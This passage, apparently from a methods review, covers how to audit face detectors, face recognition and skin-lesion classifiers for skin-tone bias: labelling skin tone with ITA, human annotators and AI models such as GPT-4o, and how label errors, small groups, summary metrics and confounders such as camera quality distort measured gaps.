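In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) reported much better results with a fully automatic program. It finds the forearms or the bridge of the nose in a picture, computes ITA from the pixels, and looks up the matching Monk shade. No table for converting ITA to Monk shades existed, so they calculated the ITA of each of the ten official Monk colours and set the boundaries halfway between neighbouring values.

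They tested the program on body scans of 214 patients in Munich and on about 550 AI-generated pictures of people. For the patients, they report an accuracy of 89% for the face and 92% for the arm on the Monk scale, but 20% for the face and under 1% for the arm on the Fitzpatrick scale.

Ulrich and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was off by no more than 10%, which allows an error of about one shade on the ten-shade Monk scale but less than one type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. With a margin of 20%, or about one Fitzpatrick type, the program's accuracy on the Fitzpatrick scale rose to 42% for the face and 6% for the arm. The program still did much better on the Monk scale, but its roughly 90% accuracy there counts answers that were off by about one shade as correct.

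The program's accuracy also varied by shade, from 0% to almost 100%. When every Monk shade counted equally, accuracy for the patients fell to 68% for the face and 66% for the arm. The clinic had few dark-skinned patients, so the researchers added generated pictures, but those don't test how the program handles real photos of dark skin.

The program worked with scans taken in a standard pose by a fixed system. With ordinary photographs, its table would have the same problem as the ITA bands. Halving the light would move the person in the earlier example from 33 degrees to −17 degrees, and so from Monk shade 5 to shade 7. An audit whose dark group starts at shade 7 would then place this person in the dark group instead of the light group.

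### AI models that look at the whole picture

Unlike ITA, an AI model can use the background, clothes and shadows to judge the lighting, as human annotators do. Matias and colleagues trained a neural network on the 42,313 pictures in their dataset. All pictures of the same person had the same Monk label, so the network had to learn to predict the same shade for that person in different lighting. Its prediction was within one shade of the label 90% of the time with the full picture and 76% with only the skin, on a score that gave rarer shades more weight.

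On people it had not seen before, the network predicted the exact shade 43% of the time, about as often as the dataset's human annotators agreed with each other. On FACET, a separate dataset with its own images and labels, it was exactly right 27% of the time and within one shade 70% of the time. An older method based on ITA, which uses eight categories, was right 12% of the time on Matias and colleagues' dataset, compared with 13% for random guessing.

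Matias and colleagues also show how easily such a test can produce misleading scores. The network's average accuracy across shades was 90.5% when pictures of the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, but only 35.6% on new people. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals and match them to their labels. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of near-perfect accuracy unless the training and test sets contain different people.

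A model that uses the whole picture can also guess skin tone from race. Matias and colleagues mapped the areas that most affected the network's answers, which were mostly on the face and nearby skin. This suggests that the network wasn't relying on the background, but it could still have been using race, since the same areas show the shape of the nose and lips.

General-purpose models are more convenient because they need no special training. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025 on 7,299 pictures, about three-quarters of them AI-generated. Six annotators had sorted the pictures into six categories (dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale), judging the person's own skin tone and allowing for the lighting. Lu kept only pictures on which at least four annotators agreed. When the annotators tried the Monk and von Luschan scales instead, they reached agreement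 on fewer than 30% of the pictures.

| Labeller | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 43.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 41.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.5 |
| ITA from skin pixels | 24.8 |
| Network trained on TrueSkin | 74.2 |

The general-purpose models tended to choose shades that were too light, although they often labelled brown skin as dark. Some of their errors may come from the way Lu scored the answers. Each model had to describe the person's skin tone in one word, which Lu matched to a category. "Black" counted as dark and "Caucasian" as light. A model that answered with a racial term for someone with brown or pale skin therefore got the category wrong, even if it could have picked the right one from a list. However, the models did slightly worse when Lu gave them a list.

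The trained network was off by more than one category on only 2.2% of its test pictures. However, it had learned from the same annotators' labels, and its accuracy fell to 30.6% on a separate collection of dermatology pictures with Fitzpatrick labels. All the scores might also be lower on ordinary photographs, because Lu's selection removed the pictures that people found hardest to label.

Today's leading models are far more capable than the five that Lu tested, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. The test is more useful for showing what an auditor needs to check, which is how a model's labels compare with people's labels on the auditor's own pictures, including the badly lit ones.

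### GPT-4o and the orthopaedic journals

An auditor may need correct labels for individual pictures, or only a reliable estimate of how many people in a dataset have dark skin. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) wanted the estimate. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to assign Fitzpatrick types to 2,025 figures showing skin in orthopaedic journals. They instructed it to judge natural pigment and allow for blood, iodine stains and warm surgical lamps.

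A dermatologist independently labelled 129 of the figures. GPT-4o chose the same type as the dermatologist for 45.7% of them and was within one type for 90.7%. Its answers were on average 0.39 of a type darker. After the researchers merged the six types into light, medium and dark, agreement was 67.4% and kappa was only 0.22. About 81% of these figures showed light skin, so labelling every figure light would have matched the dermatologist more often than GPT-4o did.

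The check also provides very little evidence about dark skin, because the dermatologist rated only four figures (3.1%) as dark and GPT-4o rated only six (4.7%).

Goyal and colleagues then had GPT-4o label 200 figures a second time. It chose the same Fitzpatrick type for only 69.4% of them, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The share labelled as having dark skin was 6.0% the first time and 5.0% the second, and no figure's label changed between light and dark.

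GPT-4o's labels were good enough for their main finding. In the full set, 4.8% of the figures showed dark skin, compared with their estimate of 12.6% for the US population. If GPT-4o tends to choose skin types that are too dark, the real share is probably lower. But the same labels would be a weak basis for comparing how well a program works on light and dark skin, because each picture has to be in the right group.

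Whether GPT-4o seems to rate skin as too light or too dark depends on who checks it. One of the researchers reviewed figures for which the model had reported low confidence and changed the skin type of 29, making 25 of them darker. The dermatologist had tended to choose lighter types than GPT-4o, though for a different set of figures.

### When the labeller and the audited system fail together

An audit is especially prone to error when the AI model that labels skin tone tends to make mistakes on the same pictures as the system being tested. Harsh shadows and glare, for example, can make a face harder to detect and its skin tone harder to judge. Random labelling errors usually make a gap between groups look smaller, but labelling errors that coincide with the tested system's errors can create a false gap or hide a real one.

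Suppose an auditor tests a face detector on 800 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned people. A quarter of each group stands in deep shade. The detector misses 2% of people in good light and 20% of people in shade, whatever their skin tone, so its true error rate is 6.5% for both groups.

Now suppose the labelling model mislabels all 200 shaded light-skinned people as dark-skinned. The light-skinned group shrinks to 600 people, all in good light, and has an error rate of 2%. The dark-skinned group grows to 400 people and has 53 misses, or about 13%. The audit reports a gap of 11 percentage points that is not caused by skin tone.

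Glare can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone is in good light except 100 of the dark-skinned people, who are in strong glare, and the detector misses 20 of those 100 and 2% of everyone else. The true error rates are 11% for dark skin and 2% for light skin. If the labelling model labels the 100 people in glare as light-skinned, the dark group's measured error rate falls to 2% and the light group's rises to 4%. In the audit, the detector would then appear to work slightly better on dark skin.

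These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above tested a labelling model and an audited system for shared errors. But Lu gives two examples of different labellers failing on the same picture. In one, a person with brown skin is lit from behind, and all five general-purpose models and the ITA method labelled the skin dark. In the other, a person with tan skin has strong reflections on the face. Four of the models and the ITA method labelled the skin light, and the fifth model labelled it medium. A majority vote among the models would not have corrected either error.

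Auditors can reduce the risk by labelling a different picture from the one they test. If a dataset has several pictures of each person, they can label the best-lit one and use that label for the rest, which is close to what Matias and colleagues did. If each person has only one picture, human annotators can check the labels on a random sample and on a sample of the pictures where the audited system failed. The labelling errors among those failures would show whether the labelling system and the audited system have the same weaknesses.

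### Whether uncontrolled photographs are good enough

Howard and colleagues argue that auditors should not measure skin tone from pictures "captured in an uncontrolled environment or scraped off the web". Schumann and colleagues trained people to label skin tone in such pictures and found that their labels were consistent, even when the lighting was poor.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different methods. Howard and colleagues' strongest evidence is about the average lightness of skin pixels, whereas Schumann and colleagues tested people who could see the whole picture. The camera experiment by Cook and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Howard, gives some support to both findings, because its raters corrected for most of the difference between cameras but their ratings were biased by race.

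How much that bias matters depends on what auditors mean by skin tone. If they mean reflectance, a rating that shifts with race is wrong even if every annotator agrees on it. If they mean perceived tone, as Schumann and colleagues did, the effect of race is part of what they want to record. Agreement between annotators is therefore much better evidence that ratings are valid for Schumann and colleagues' purpose than for Howard's.

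In an audit of apparent skin colour, the 38-unit differences between pictures of the same person are real differences in the pixels that a face detector has to process. They become errors only if the auditor presents the results as a comparison between light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

Howard and colleagues seem right to reject pixel averages from uncontrolled photographs as a measure of a person's skin, but their evidence doesn't justify rejecting every human label. Several trained annotators can probably separate clearly light from clearly dark skin in ordinary pictures. They are less likely to label someone correctly when the person's skin tone is close to a boundary between categories or the lighting is extreme. Their labels can't show whether an error comes from the skin itself or from something that made the person look darker.

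### Why light affects age and gender less

Age and gender labels do not depend on the absolute colour of the skin. Halving the light halves every pixel value but preserves the contrast between neighbouring areas. A wrinkle that reflects half as much light as the surrounding skin is still half as bright as that skin in a dimmer image. The outline of a beard, the length of hair and the shape of a jaw also stay the same. Dimming does change the overall brightness of the skin pixels, which is the main thing ITA measures.

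Bad lighting can still cause mistakes about age and gender. Glare can hide wrinkles and make someone look younger, and deep shadow can hide a beard. But darkening a picture always lowers ITA, while its effect on apparent age or gender follows no simple formula.

Using AI models as labellers is risky for gender too. An auditor who had used the IBM program tested in *Gender Shades* to label gender in another dataset might have counted about a third of the darker-skinned women as men. If the system under test had made the same mistakes, its answers would have matched the labels and the audit would have missed the errors.

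## Small groups and wrong labels

Whatever method an auditor uses to label skin tone, the darkest group often has few people in it, and some of them are mislabeled. Small numbers make a measured gap uncertain. Wrong labels usually make the gap look smaller than it is, and they distort it most when the group is rare.

### How rare the smallest groups are

In dermatology, dark skin is scarce in some datasets, and in others nobody has recorded skin tone at all. Mendi, Kose and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, describe the main public collections of skin images. Fitzpatrick17k combines two online atlases, and SCIN contains pictures that internet users contributed in response to advertisements. The table compares these collections with face and general-image datasets:

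| Dataset | Size | Smallest skin group | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | about 50,000 people | votes for MST 10 | 3 |
| FFHQ-Ageing | 70,000 faces | dark and yellow pixels | 4.7 |
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs | lightest of six swatches | 5 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 images | types V and VI | 13 |
| SCIN | over 10,000 images | type VI | 0.6 |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 images | not recorded | – |
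| BCN20000 | 19,424 images | not recorded | – |
| SLICE-3D | about 400,000 images | not recorded | – |

For the last three datasets, Mendi and colleagues list patients' age and gender but not skin tone. An auditor could compare a melanoma detector's results for men and women on SLICE-3D straight away, but would have to label skin tone before comparing results by skin tone. The same is true of the everyday photographs in MIAP, whose labels cover only gender and age. In *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of 125 studies, Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) also name the shortage of images of dark skin as a problem in many public datasets.

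Dark skin isn't always the rare category, as FHIBE shows. Old age can also be nearly as rare as very dark skin, since only 5% of the people in FACET are labeled "over 65".

Automatic labelling can make a small group even smaller. Schumann and colleagues point out that most labelling programs must first find a face or a person. If they miss dark-skinned people more often, fewer of those people get a label. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) treats missing labels as part of the measurement, because the way labels go missing can change both the gap an auditor finds and the fix the auditor recommends.

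### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a detector finds 98% of light-skinned people and 96% of dark-skinned people. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% *power*), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two groups don't differ. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

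Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' recall, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The result is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 people in each group.

Finding 1,140 people from a rare group in a random sample takes far more pictures:

| Group's share of the sample | People needed to find 1,140 | People needed if everyone else is the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
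| 3% | 38,000 | 25,500 |
| 5% | 23,000 | 15,500 |
| 21% | 5,400 | 4,100 |

These are roughly the shares of people with votes for MST 10, people over 65, and women in FACET. The last column is lower because a random sample that large also contains thousands of people from outside the group. Recall for those people can be estimated almost exactly, so about 770 people from the 3% or 5% group are enough. Even so, an audit by very dark skin needs about six times as many people as an audit by gender, even if every label is correct.

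Large gaps are much easier to find. Telling a 20% error rate from a 10% one takes about 200 people per group, and some of the gaps in *Gender Shades* were wider than that. Telling 99% recall from 98% takes about 2,300 per group. Audits therefore tend to need more people as systems improve.

For some systems, only a few of the people in a group count towards recall. Every person in a detector's test set is a positive case, but a skin-cancer classifier's recall depends only on people who have cancer. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN*, a study of audits of medical risk models, that the number of positive cases in the smaller group is what matters. In SCIN, 1.35% of the images show malignant or premalignant conditions and 0.57% show type VI skin. If the two were unrelated, 10,000 images would include, on average, 135 with such conditions, fewer than one of them on type VI skin.

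Combining attributes causes the same problem. If 21% of people are women, 3% have very dark skin, and gender and skin tone are unrelated, only 0.63% are women with very dark skin. A random sample would need about 181,000 people to include 1,140 of them, compared with about 109,000 to include the same number of women over 65.

FACET has 1,245 people with votes for MST 10. Perhaps 260 of them are women, and only about 13 of those women would be over 65. If a detector found 96% of the 260 women, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 93.6% to 98.4%, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the detector works as well for them as for a group with 98% recall.

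### Wrong labels usually shrink the gap

Consider an invented sample of 10,000 people, 500 of whom have dark skin. A program makes mistakes on 20% of the dark-skinned people and 10% of the others, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Annotators label 80% of the dark-skinned people correctly and 95% of the others:

| | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned | Program's error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
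| Labelled dark | 400 | 475 | 14.6 |
| Labelled light | 100 | 9,025 | 10.1 |

Annotators seldom mislabel light-skinned people, but there are so many of them that only 46% of the people labelled dark have dark skin. The measured gap is about 4.5 points.

The general formula is:

measured gap = true gap × (D − L)

D is the share of people labelled dark who actually have dark skin, and L is the share of people labelled light who actually have dark skin. In the example, 10 × (0.457 − 0.011) is about 4.5. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula for gaps in recall.

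The formula assumes that, among people with the same true skin tone, the program is just as likely to fail on those with wrong labels as on those with correct ones. Under this assumption, label errors can only shrink the measured gap or leave it unchanged.

Changing the size of the group and the quality of the labels separately shows how much each contributes:

| Dark-skinned share | Labelled correctly (dark / light) | Measured gap (points) |
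|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% / 95% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 80% / 95% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 97% / 97% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 97% / 97% | 9.4 |

The last row is close to what an auditor might get for gender, with two equal groups and few wrong labels. But even with labels that accurate, the measured gap would be more than a third smaller than the true gap if the group made up only 5% of the sample. Skin-tone bias is therefore harder to measure in this example partly because the group is rare, which can also be true of old people.

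The measured gap also depends on which people are mislabelled. If the annotators in the first row still missed 20% of the dark-skinned people but never labelled a light-skinned person dark, the measured gap would be 9.9 points. If they found every dark-skinned person but labelled 5% of the light-skinned people dark, it would be 5.1 points. An auditor studying a rare group should therefore be strict about who goes into it, even though this leaves fewer people to analyse. Awasthi and colleagues find that when the groups are the same size, a given number of labelling errors distorts the measured gap least if all the errors fall on one group.

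Label error also increases the sample an auditor needs. If recall is 98% for one group and 96% for the other, and the smaller group makes up 5% of the sample, an auditor with perfect labels needs about 15,500 people to detect the gap. With labels from the annotators in the example, the measured gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.9, and detecting it takes about 34,000 people. Collecting more pictures would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.9 points instead of 2.

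### Dim light can inflate the gap

The assumption behind the formula fails when the annotators and the program tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, as in the earlier example of faces in deep shade. In the sample of 10,000, suppose the 475 light-skinned people labelled dark were all in dim light, and the program made mistakes on 40% of them. If its overall error rate for light-skinned people is still 10%, its error rate for the rest of them must be slightly below 10%.

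The error rate is now 30.9% in the group labelled dark and 8.5% in the group labelled light. The measured gap is about 22 points, more than twice the true gap. Each group has the same number of correct labels as before, so an auditor who knew only the annotators' accuracy couldn't tell whether to expect a measured gap of 4.5 points or 22. If the program failed on about 19% of the people in dim light, the two distortions would cancel out and the auditor would measure the true gap of 10 points by luck.

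Awasthi and colleagues found overestimates in real data, though they used census records rather than images. They trained seven models to guess people's gender, then used the guesses to measure a gender gap in another program that predicted income. The true gap was 11.5 points. Six of the seven models produced overestimates, and one produced an estimate of 20.5 points even though its guesses were about as accurate as the others'. The models used many of the same facts as the income program, such as occupation, so their errors were related to its errors. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) also shows, using mortgage data, that wrong group labels can raise or lower a measured disparity, depending on how the labeling errors relate to the outcomes.

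### Finding more people from a rare group

The most direct remedy for a small group is *targeted sampling*, or deliberately looking for more of its members. *Gender Shades* did this by choosing which countries to sample from, and FHIBE did it by recruiting participants.

A cheap labeller can also screen pictures first, so that careful annotators check only the people it labels as dark-skinned. If the error-prone annotators from the example screened 28,500 random pictures, they would label about 2,500 people as dark-skinned, and 1,140 of those would actually have dark skin. A more careful team would then need to label only those 2,500 people, compared with about 23,000 from a random sample to find the same number with dark skin. At 35 cents a label and ten labels per person, the careful labels would cost about $9,000 instead of $80,000.

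However, the search misses a fifth of the dark-skinned people. Those it misses may be in bright light, which makes their skin look paler and may make their faces easier to detect. The auditor would then overestimate the program's error rate on dark skin. A deliberately unbalanced sample also gives the wrong overall error rate unless the auditor weights the groups by their real shares.

### Confidence intervals

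Faster R-CNN missed 3.5% of people at MST 10 in FACET and 1.6% at MST 1, a gap of 1.9 points. With 1,245 people in the darker group and about 5,000 in the lighter one, the 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the gap could vary by chance, runs from roughly 0.8 to 3.0 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because people in the same photograph share its lighting and aren't independent cases.

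The usual formula for an interval fails in very small groups. If a program makes no mistakes on 20 people, the formula gives an error rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian method for such groups. It first treats all error rates as equally likely, then updates their probabilities with the data. Under this method, no mistakes on 20 people is compatible with an error rate of up to about 16%.

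Ferrara and colleagues switch to the Bayesian method when fewer than 30 people in either group have one of the two possible results. A group with 96% recall therefore needs about 750 people before the usual formula applies, because a smaller group would have fewer than 30 misses.

Some groups are too small for a test to show a difference, however extreme their results. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when 90% of all people get an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before a test can show that it is worse off. This is because 35 people would all get that decision by chance about 2.5% of the time.

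A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a system treats groups equally. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. An auditor can help readers distinguish a group that was too small from a true absence of disparity by publishing the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

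*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. This *significant excess* is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, which would be about 0.8 points for the FACET gap. The measure prevents false alarms, but a small group with a serious problem can score zero, so an auditor should describe a small group's zero score as unresolved.

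Face-verification audits need a different calculation of uncertainty because they test pairs of photographs. A thousand photographs make 499,500 pairs, but each photograph appears in 999 of them, so one bad picture can affect many results. Auditors often estimate uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples from the original data and recalculates the result. *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* explains that the ordinary bootstrap isn't valid for face-verification error rates and that the resampled results need recentring.

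None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels. In the example with 10,000 people and a measured gap of 4.5 points, the 95% interval is about 2 to 7 points, which doesn't include the true gap of 10.

### Using every shade

An auditor can fit a curve to the error rate across all the shades instead of dividing people into light and dark groups. Data from the medium shades then helps to estimate the trend, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the few people in shade 10.

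A common choice is *logistic regression*, which assumes that each step along the scale multiplies the odds of a mistake by the same amount. For the invented program whose errors rose sharply after shade 6, the estimated factor is about 1.6 per shade, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 1.9, which is strong evidence of a trend from only 1,000 people.

But the curve hides where the trouble starts:

| Shade | Actual error rate (%) | Fitted error rate (%) |
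|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 30 | 27 |

The method turns the jump between shades 6 and 7 into a gradual slope. A more flexible curve could follow the jump, but fitting it would require data from more people at the dark end of the scale. The method also treats all steps on the scale as equal in size, which is true for years of age but often not for skin-tone shades.

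### Keeping annotators' disagreement

If seven of ten annotators put someone in the dark group, a single majority label discards the other three votes. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) prefer to keep probabilities instead of single labels. They studied medical data in which a program estimates patients' race from their names and addresses. Applied to skin tone, their method would count the person in this example as 0.7 of a dark-skinned person and 0.3 of a light-skinned one.

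Weighting people by their chances of being dark- or light-skinned doesn't necessarily recover the true gap. In the main example, the chance of being dark-skinned is 46% for someone labelled dark and 1% for someone labelled light. The weighted gap is 3.3 points, even lower than the 4.5 points from the labels alone.

Fitting a straight line works better here. The error rate rises by 4.5 points as the chance of having dark skin rises by about 45 points, so extending the line from 0% to 100% gives the correct gap of 10 points. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the weighted calculation gives a lower bound on the true gap and the straight-line calculation gives an upper bound.

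Real votes contain more information than the two probabilities in this example, but the share of annotators who choose a skin tone is not necessarily the probability that it is correct. If a light-skinned person stands in deep shadow, all ten annotators may choose a dark tone. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest testing how much such errors could change the measured gap. The auditor assumes a range of possible errors in the probabilities, separately for people the program got right and people it got wrong, and reports the resulting range of gaps. This shows the uncertainty, but the range may be too wide to support a conclusion.

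### Correcting the gap with a checked sample

An auditor can estimate how often the original labels are wrong by relabeling some of the people more carefully, then use the formula to undo the shrinkage. In the main example, dividing 4.5 by 0.45 gives 10.

Awasthi and colleagues tried this with English and German football players. One program predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another predicted nationality from the player's name, with an error rate of 25%. The true gap in recall between the two nationalities averaged 14 points. Estimates based directly on the predicted nationalities were off by 8.3 points on average. After correction with 250 players of known nationality, the average error fell to 4.6 points. With only 100 such players, the average error was 5.4 points, less than the 8.4 points from measuring the gap on those 100 players alone.

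The correction failed on the census data, where errors in the guessed gender were related to errors in the income predictions. The uncorrected estimate was the most accurate there. A skin-tone audit of badly lit photographs could have the same problem. Awasthi and colleagues give a more general formula for this case, but using it also requires the auditor to estimate how often the labels are wrong among the people the program classified correctly.

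They also found that fewer labels needed checking when they chose the people whose group the labeller was least sure about, rather than choosing people at random. But this could miss mistakes the labeller is sure about, such as labelling a light-skinned person in deep shade as dark-skinned.

A random sample of 250 people checked for label errors would include only about 12 from a 5% group, too few to estimate how often annotators mislabel them. If the auditor drew half the sample from people labelled dark, that half alone would include about 57 people who are actually dark-skinned. The correction also magnifies random error. In the 10,000-person example, the interval of 2 to 7 points becomes about 5 to 15 points, and uncertainty about the label errors would widen it further.

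The correction is only as accurate as the checked labels. If the panel that produced them misjudges the skin tone of people photographed in dim light in the same way as the original annotators, that error will remain.

### When summary scores disagree

Auditors who compare many groups often reduce the results to one number, such as the difference between the best and worst group. This number tends to grow as more groups are compared, even when a system works equally well for everyone.

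Suppose a program is correct for 80% of people in every group, and an auditor divides 5,000 people evenly. Chance alone would produce these average differences between the best and worst groups:

| Division | Groups | People in each | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 2 | 2,500 | 0.9 |
| Ten shades | 10 | 500 | 5.5 |
| Ten shades, two genders, three age bands | 60 | 83 | 20 |

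An auditor who compared the first two rows would conclude that the program had a much larger problem with skin tone than with gender, although it had neither problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, ran simulations of this kind and found that all six summary scores they examined exaggerated the differences between groups.

They take the variance of the groups' results and subtract the part that chance would produce. With 100 groups of 50 people and 80% accuracy in every group, chance alone gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032, which corresponds to a typical spread of 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting 0.0032 makes the corrected variance zero on average.

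Confidence intervals need a second correction because the bootstrap adds random variation to that already in the data. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value at most 15% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With both corrections, they contained it at least 93% of the time. On census data divided by race and age, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in recall, but the corrected ones included zero.

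Summary scores can also disagree when there is no random error, because they give different weight to small groups. In this invented example, lighter men and lighter women each make up 45% of the sample, and darker men and darker women each make up 5%:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, lighter men (%) | 2 | 2 |
| Error rate, lighter women (%) | 2 | 6 |
| Error rate, darker men (%) | 2 | 8 |
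| Error rate, darker women (%) | 14 | 8 |
| Worst group minus best (points) | 12 | 6 |
| Average distance from overall rate, weighted by group size (points) | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Program B looks fairer by the difference between the worst and best groups, but Program A looks fairer by the weighted average, because the darker women it fails badly on are too few to affect that average much. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2023) proposes weighting groups by size to reduce the effect of unbalanced datasets. Any weighting that makes a score less sensitive to noise in small groups can also make it less sensitive to real harm to them. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should explicitly justify this choice, since it can reverse the verdict.

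Differences and ratios can also rank the same gaps in opposite orders. Error rates of 1% and 4% are closer together than 20% and 25%, but the first pair has a ratio of 4 and the second 1.25. *Fairness Under Cover* (2024) describes both kinds of score for face recognition. Ratios are especially unstable when errors are rare and groups are small. If a system's true error rate is one in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 independent tests on a group will produce no errors, and a ratio can't be calculated by dividing by a measured rate of zero.

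According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, the international standard for reporting how biometric systems perform across groups, calls for differences and ratios in error rates for each group but prescribes no single fairness score. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, likewise reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no metric reliable enough on its own.

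*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes testing whether every group probably receives a minimum level of performance, instead of whether all groups receive the same level. This avoids adding up dozens of noisy gaps but still requires data. To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 95% of a group, an auditor would need to test it on 59 members of that group, even if it found all of them.

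## Separating skin tone from race, lighting and hair

Even with perfect labels and thousands of people, a performance gap between light- and dark-skinned people doesn't show that skin tone caused it. Skin tone varies with ancestry, which also affects face shape and hair. It also varies by country, as do cameras, lighting and photographers. *Gender Shades* compared politicians from African and Nordic parliaments, so the two groups probably differed in their official photographers as well as their skin tone.

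Suppose an airport system checks 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned travellers. Its new cameras lead to errors for 1% of people and its old cameras for 5%, whatever their skin tone:

| Travellers | Errors, new cameras | Errors, old cameras | Overall error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned | 9 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 1.4 |
| Dark-skinned | 2 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 4.2 |

The measured gap is 2.8 percentage points, but lighter skin would not have helped the dark-skinned travellers. They did worse because most of them landed at the terminal with the old cameras. The camera is a *confounder*, meaning it affects errors and is also correlated with skin tone. The gap disappears if the auditor compares travellers who used the same kind of camera.

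Now suppose the old cameras cause extra errors only because they underexpose dark skin. Skin tone then causes errors by making the pictures darker. An auditor who compared only equally bright pictures would find no gap in error rates and might wrongly conclude that skin tone made no difference. Whether to adjust for brightness therefore depends on why the pictures are dark, and an auditor often can't tell that from the pictures alone.

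### Missed matches and false matches

Much of the research on causes concerns face recognition. The software computes a similarity score for two photographs and treats the faces as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. A *false non-match*, or missed match, happens when two photographs of one person score below the threshold, and a *false match* happens when photographs of two different people reach it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives examples of the consequences. Someone may have to try again to enter a building after a missed match, and a visitor may be thrown out of a sports arena after a false match.

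Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. Most systems use one threshold for everyone, so a group whose scores are all higher will have more false matches and fewer missed matches than other groups.

The two errors also tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links missed matches to poor photographs, such as those that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. False matches come mainly from similarity between faces and occur even in excellent photographs.

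### Evidence that dark skin causes failures

The best evidence on missed matches comes from the Maryland laboratory where Howard and colleagues work, which uses volunteers to test cameras for the US Department of Homeland Security. A presentation by Sirotin (2021) summarises an experiment with eleven camera systems and one matching program. Two pictures of the same person got higher similarity scores when the person's face was lighter, and lightness predicted the scores better than race did. The effect varied in strength between cameras, which suggests that the cameras were at least partly responsible.

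Sirotin (2022) reports that later tests found an effect of skin tone in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and matching program. The effect appeared among Black volunteers but not among White ones. Underexposure could explain this, because a camera that already captures fairly light skin well would capture even lighter skin only slightly better. Sirotin also says that poor pictures may explain some of the effects.

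Software can fail before it compares any faces if it doesn't find one in the picture. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, had 624 volunteers use two kiosks intended for travel checks. The researchers measured the skin on each person's temples with a colormeter the same day. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture for more than 20 times as many people as the other did. Skin lightness explained the failures better than race did. With other recorded factors held constant, the estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin in the sample to 24.34% for the darkest.

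The researchers traced the problem to an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. When they ran this detector on the better kiosk's pictures, it failed at similar rates and for similar people. This problem did not occur with portraits of the volunteers taken against a grey background, without hats or glasses. Dark skin therefore seems to have caused failures only when the detector was old and the pictures were less controlled.

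This study comes closer than most to isolating skin tone, because everyone used the same kiosks and an instrument measured the lightness of their skin. But it compared this precise measure with only three racial categories, Black, White and "Other". Lightness may have explained more than race partly because it was the finer measure.

### When noisy measurements make race look like the cause

Howard and colleagues ran a simulation to show how much the quality of measurement matters. They took the real gender, age and colormeter readings of their 345 volunteers and gave each person an invented similarity score:

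score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + noise

Age and lightness are measured in standard deviations, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. Race isn't in the formula, so it has no direct effect on the scores.

They then had a standard statistical procedure choose which of four factors (gender, age, lightness and race) best explained the scores. The procedure adds a factor if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for complexity. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers, first with the colormeter readings and then with lightness taken from photographs by various cameras on various days:

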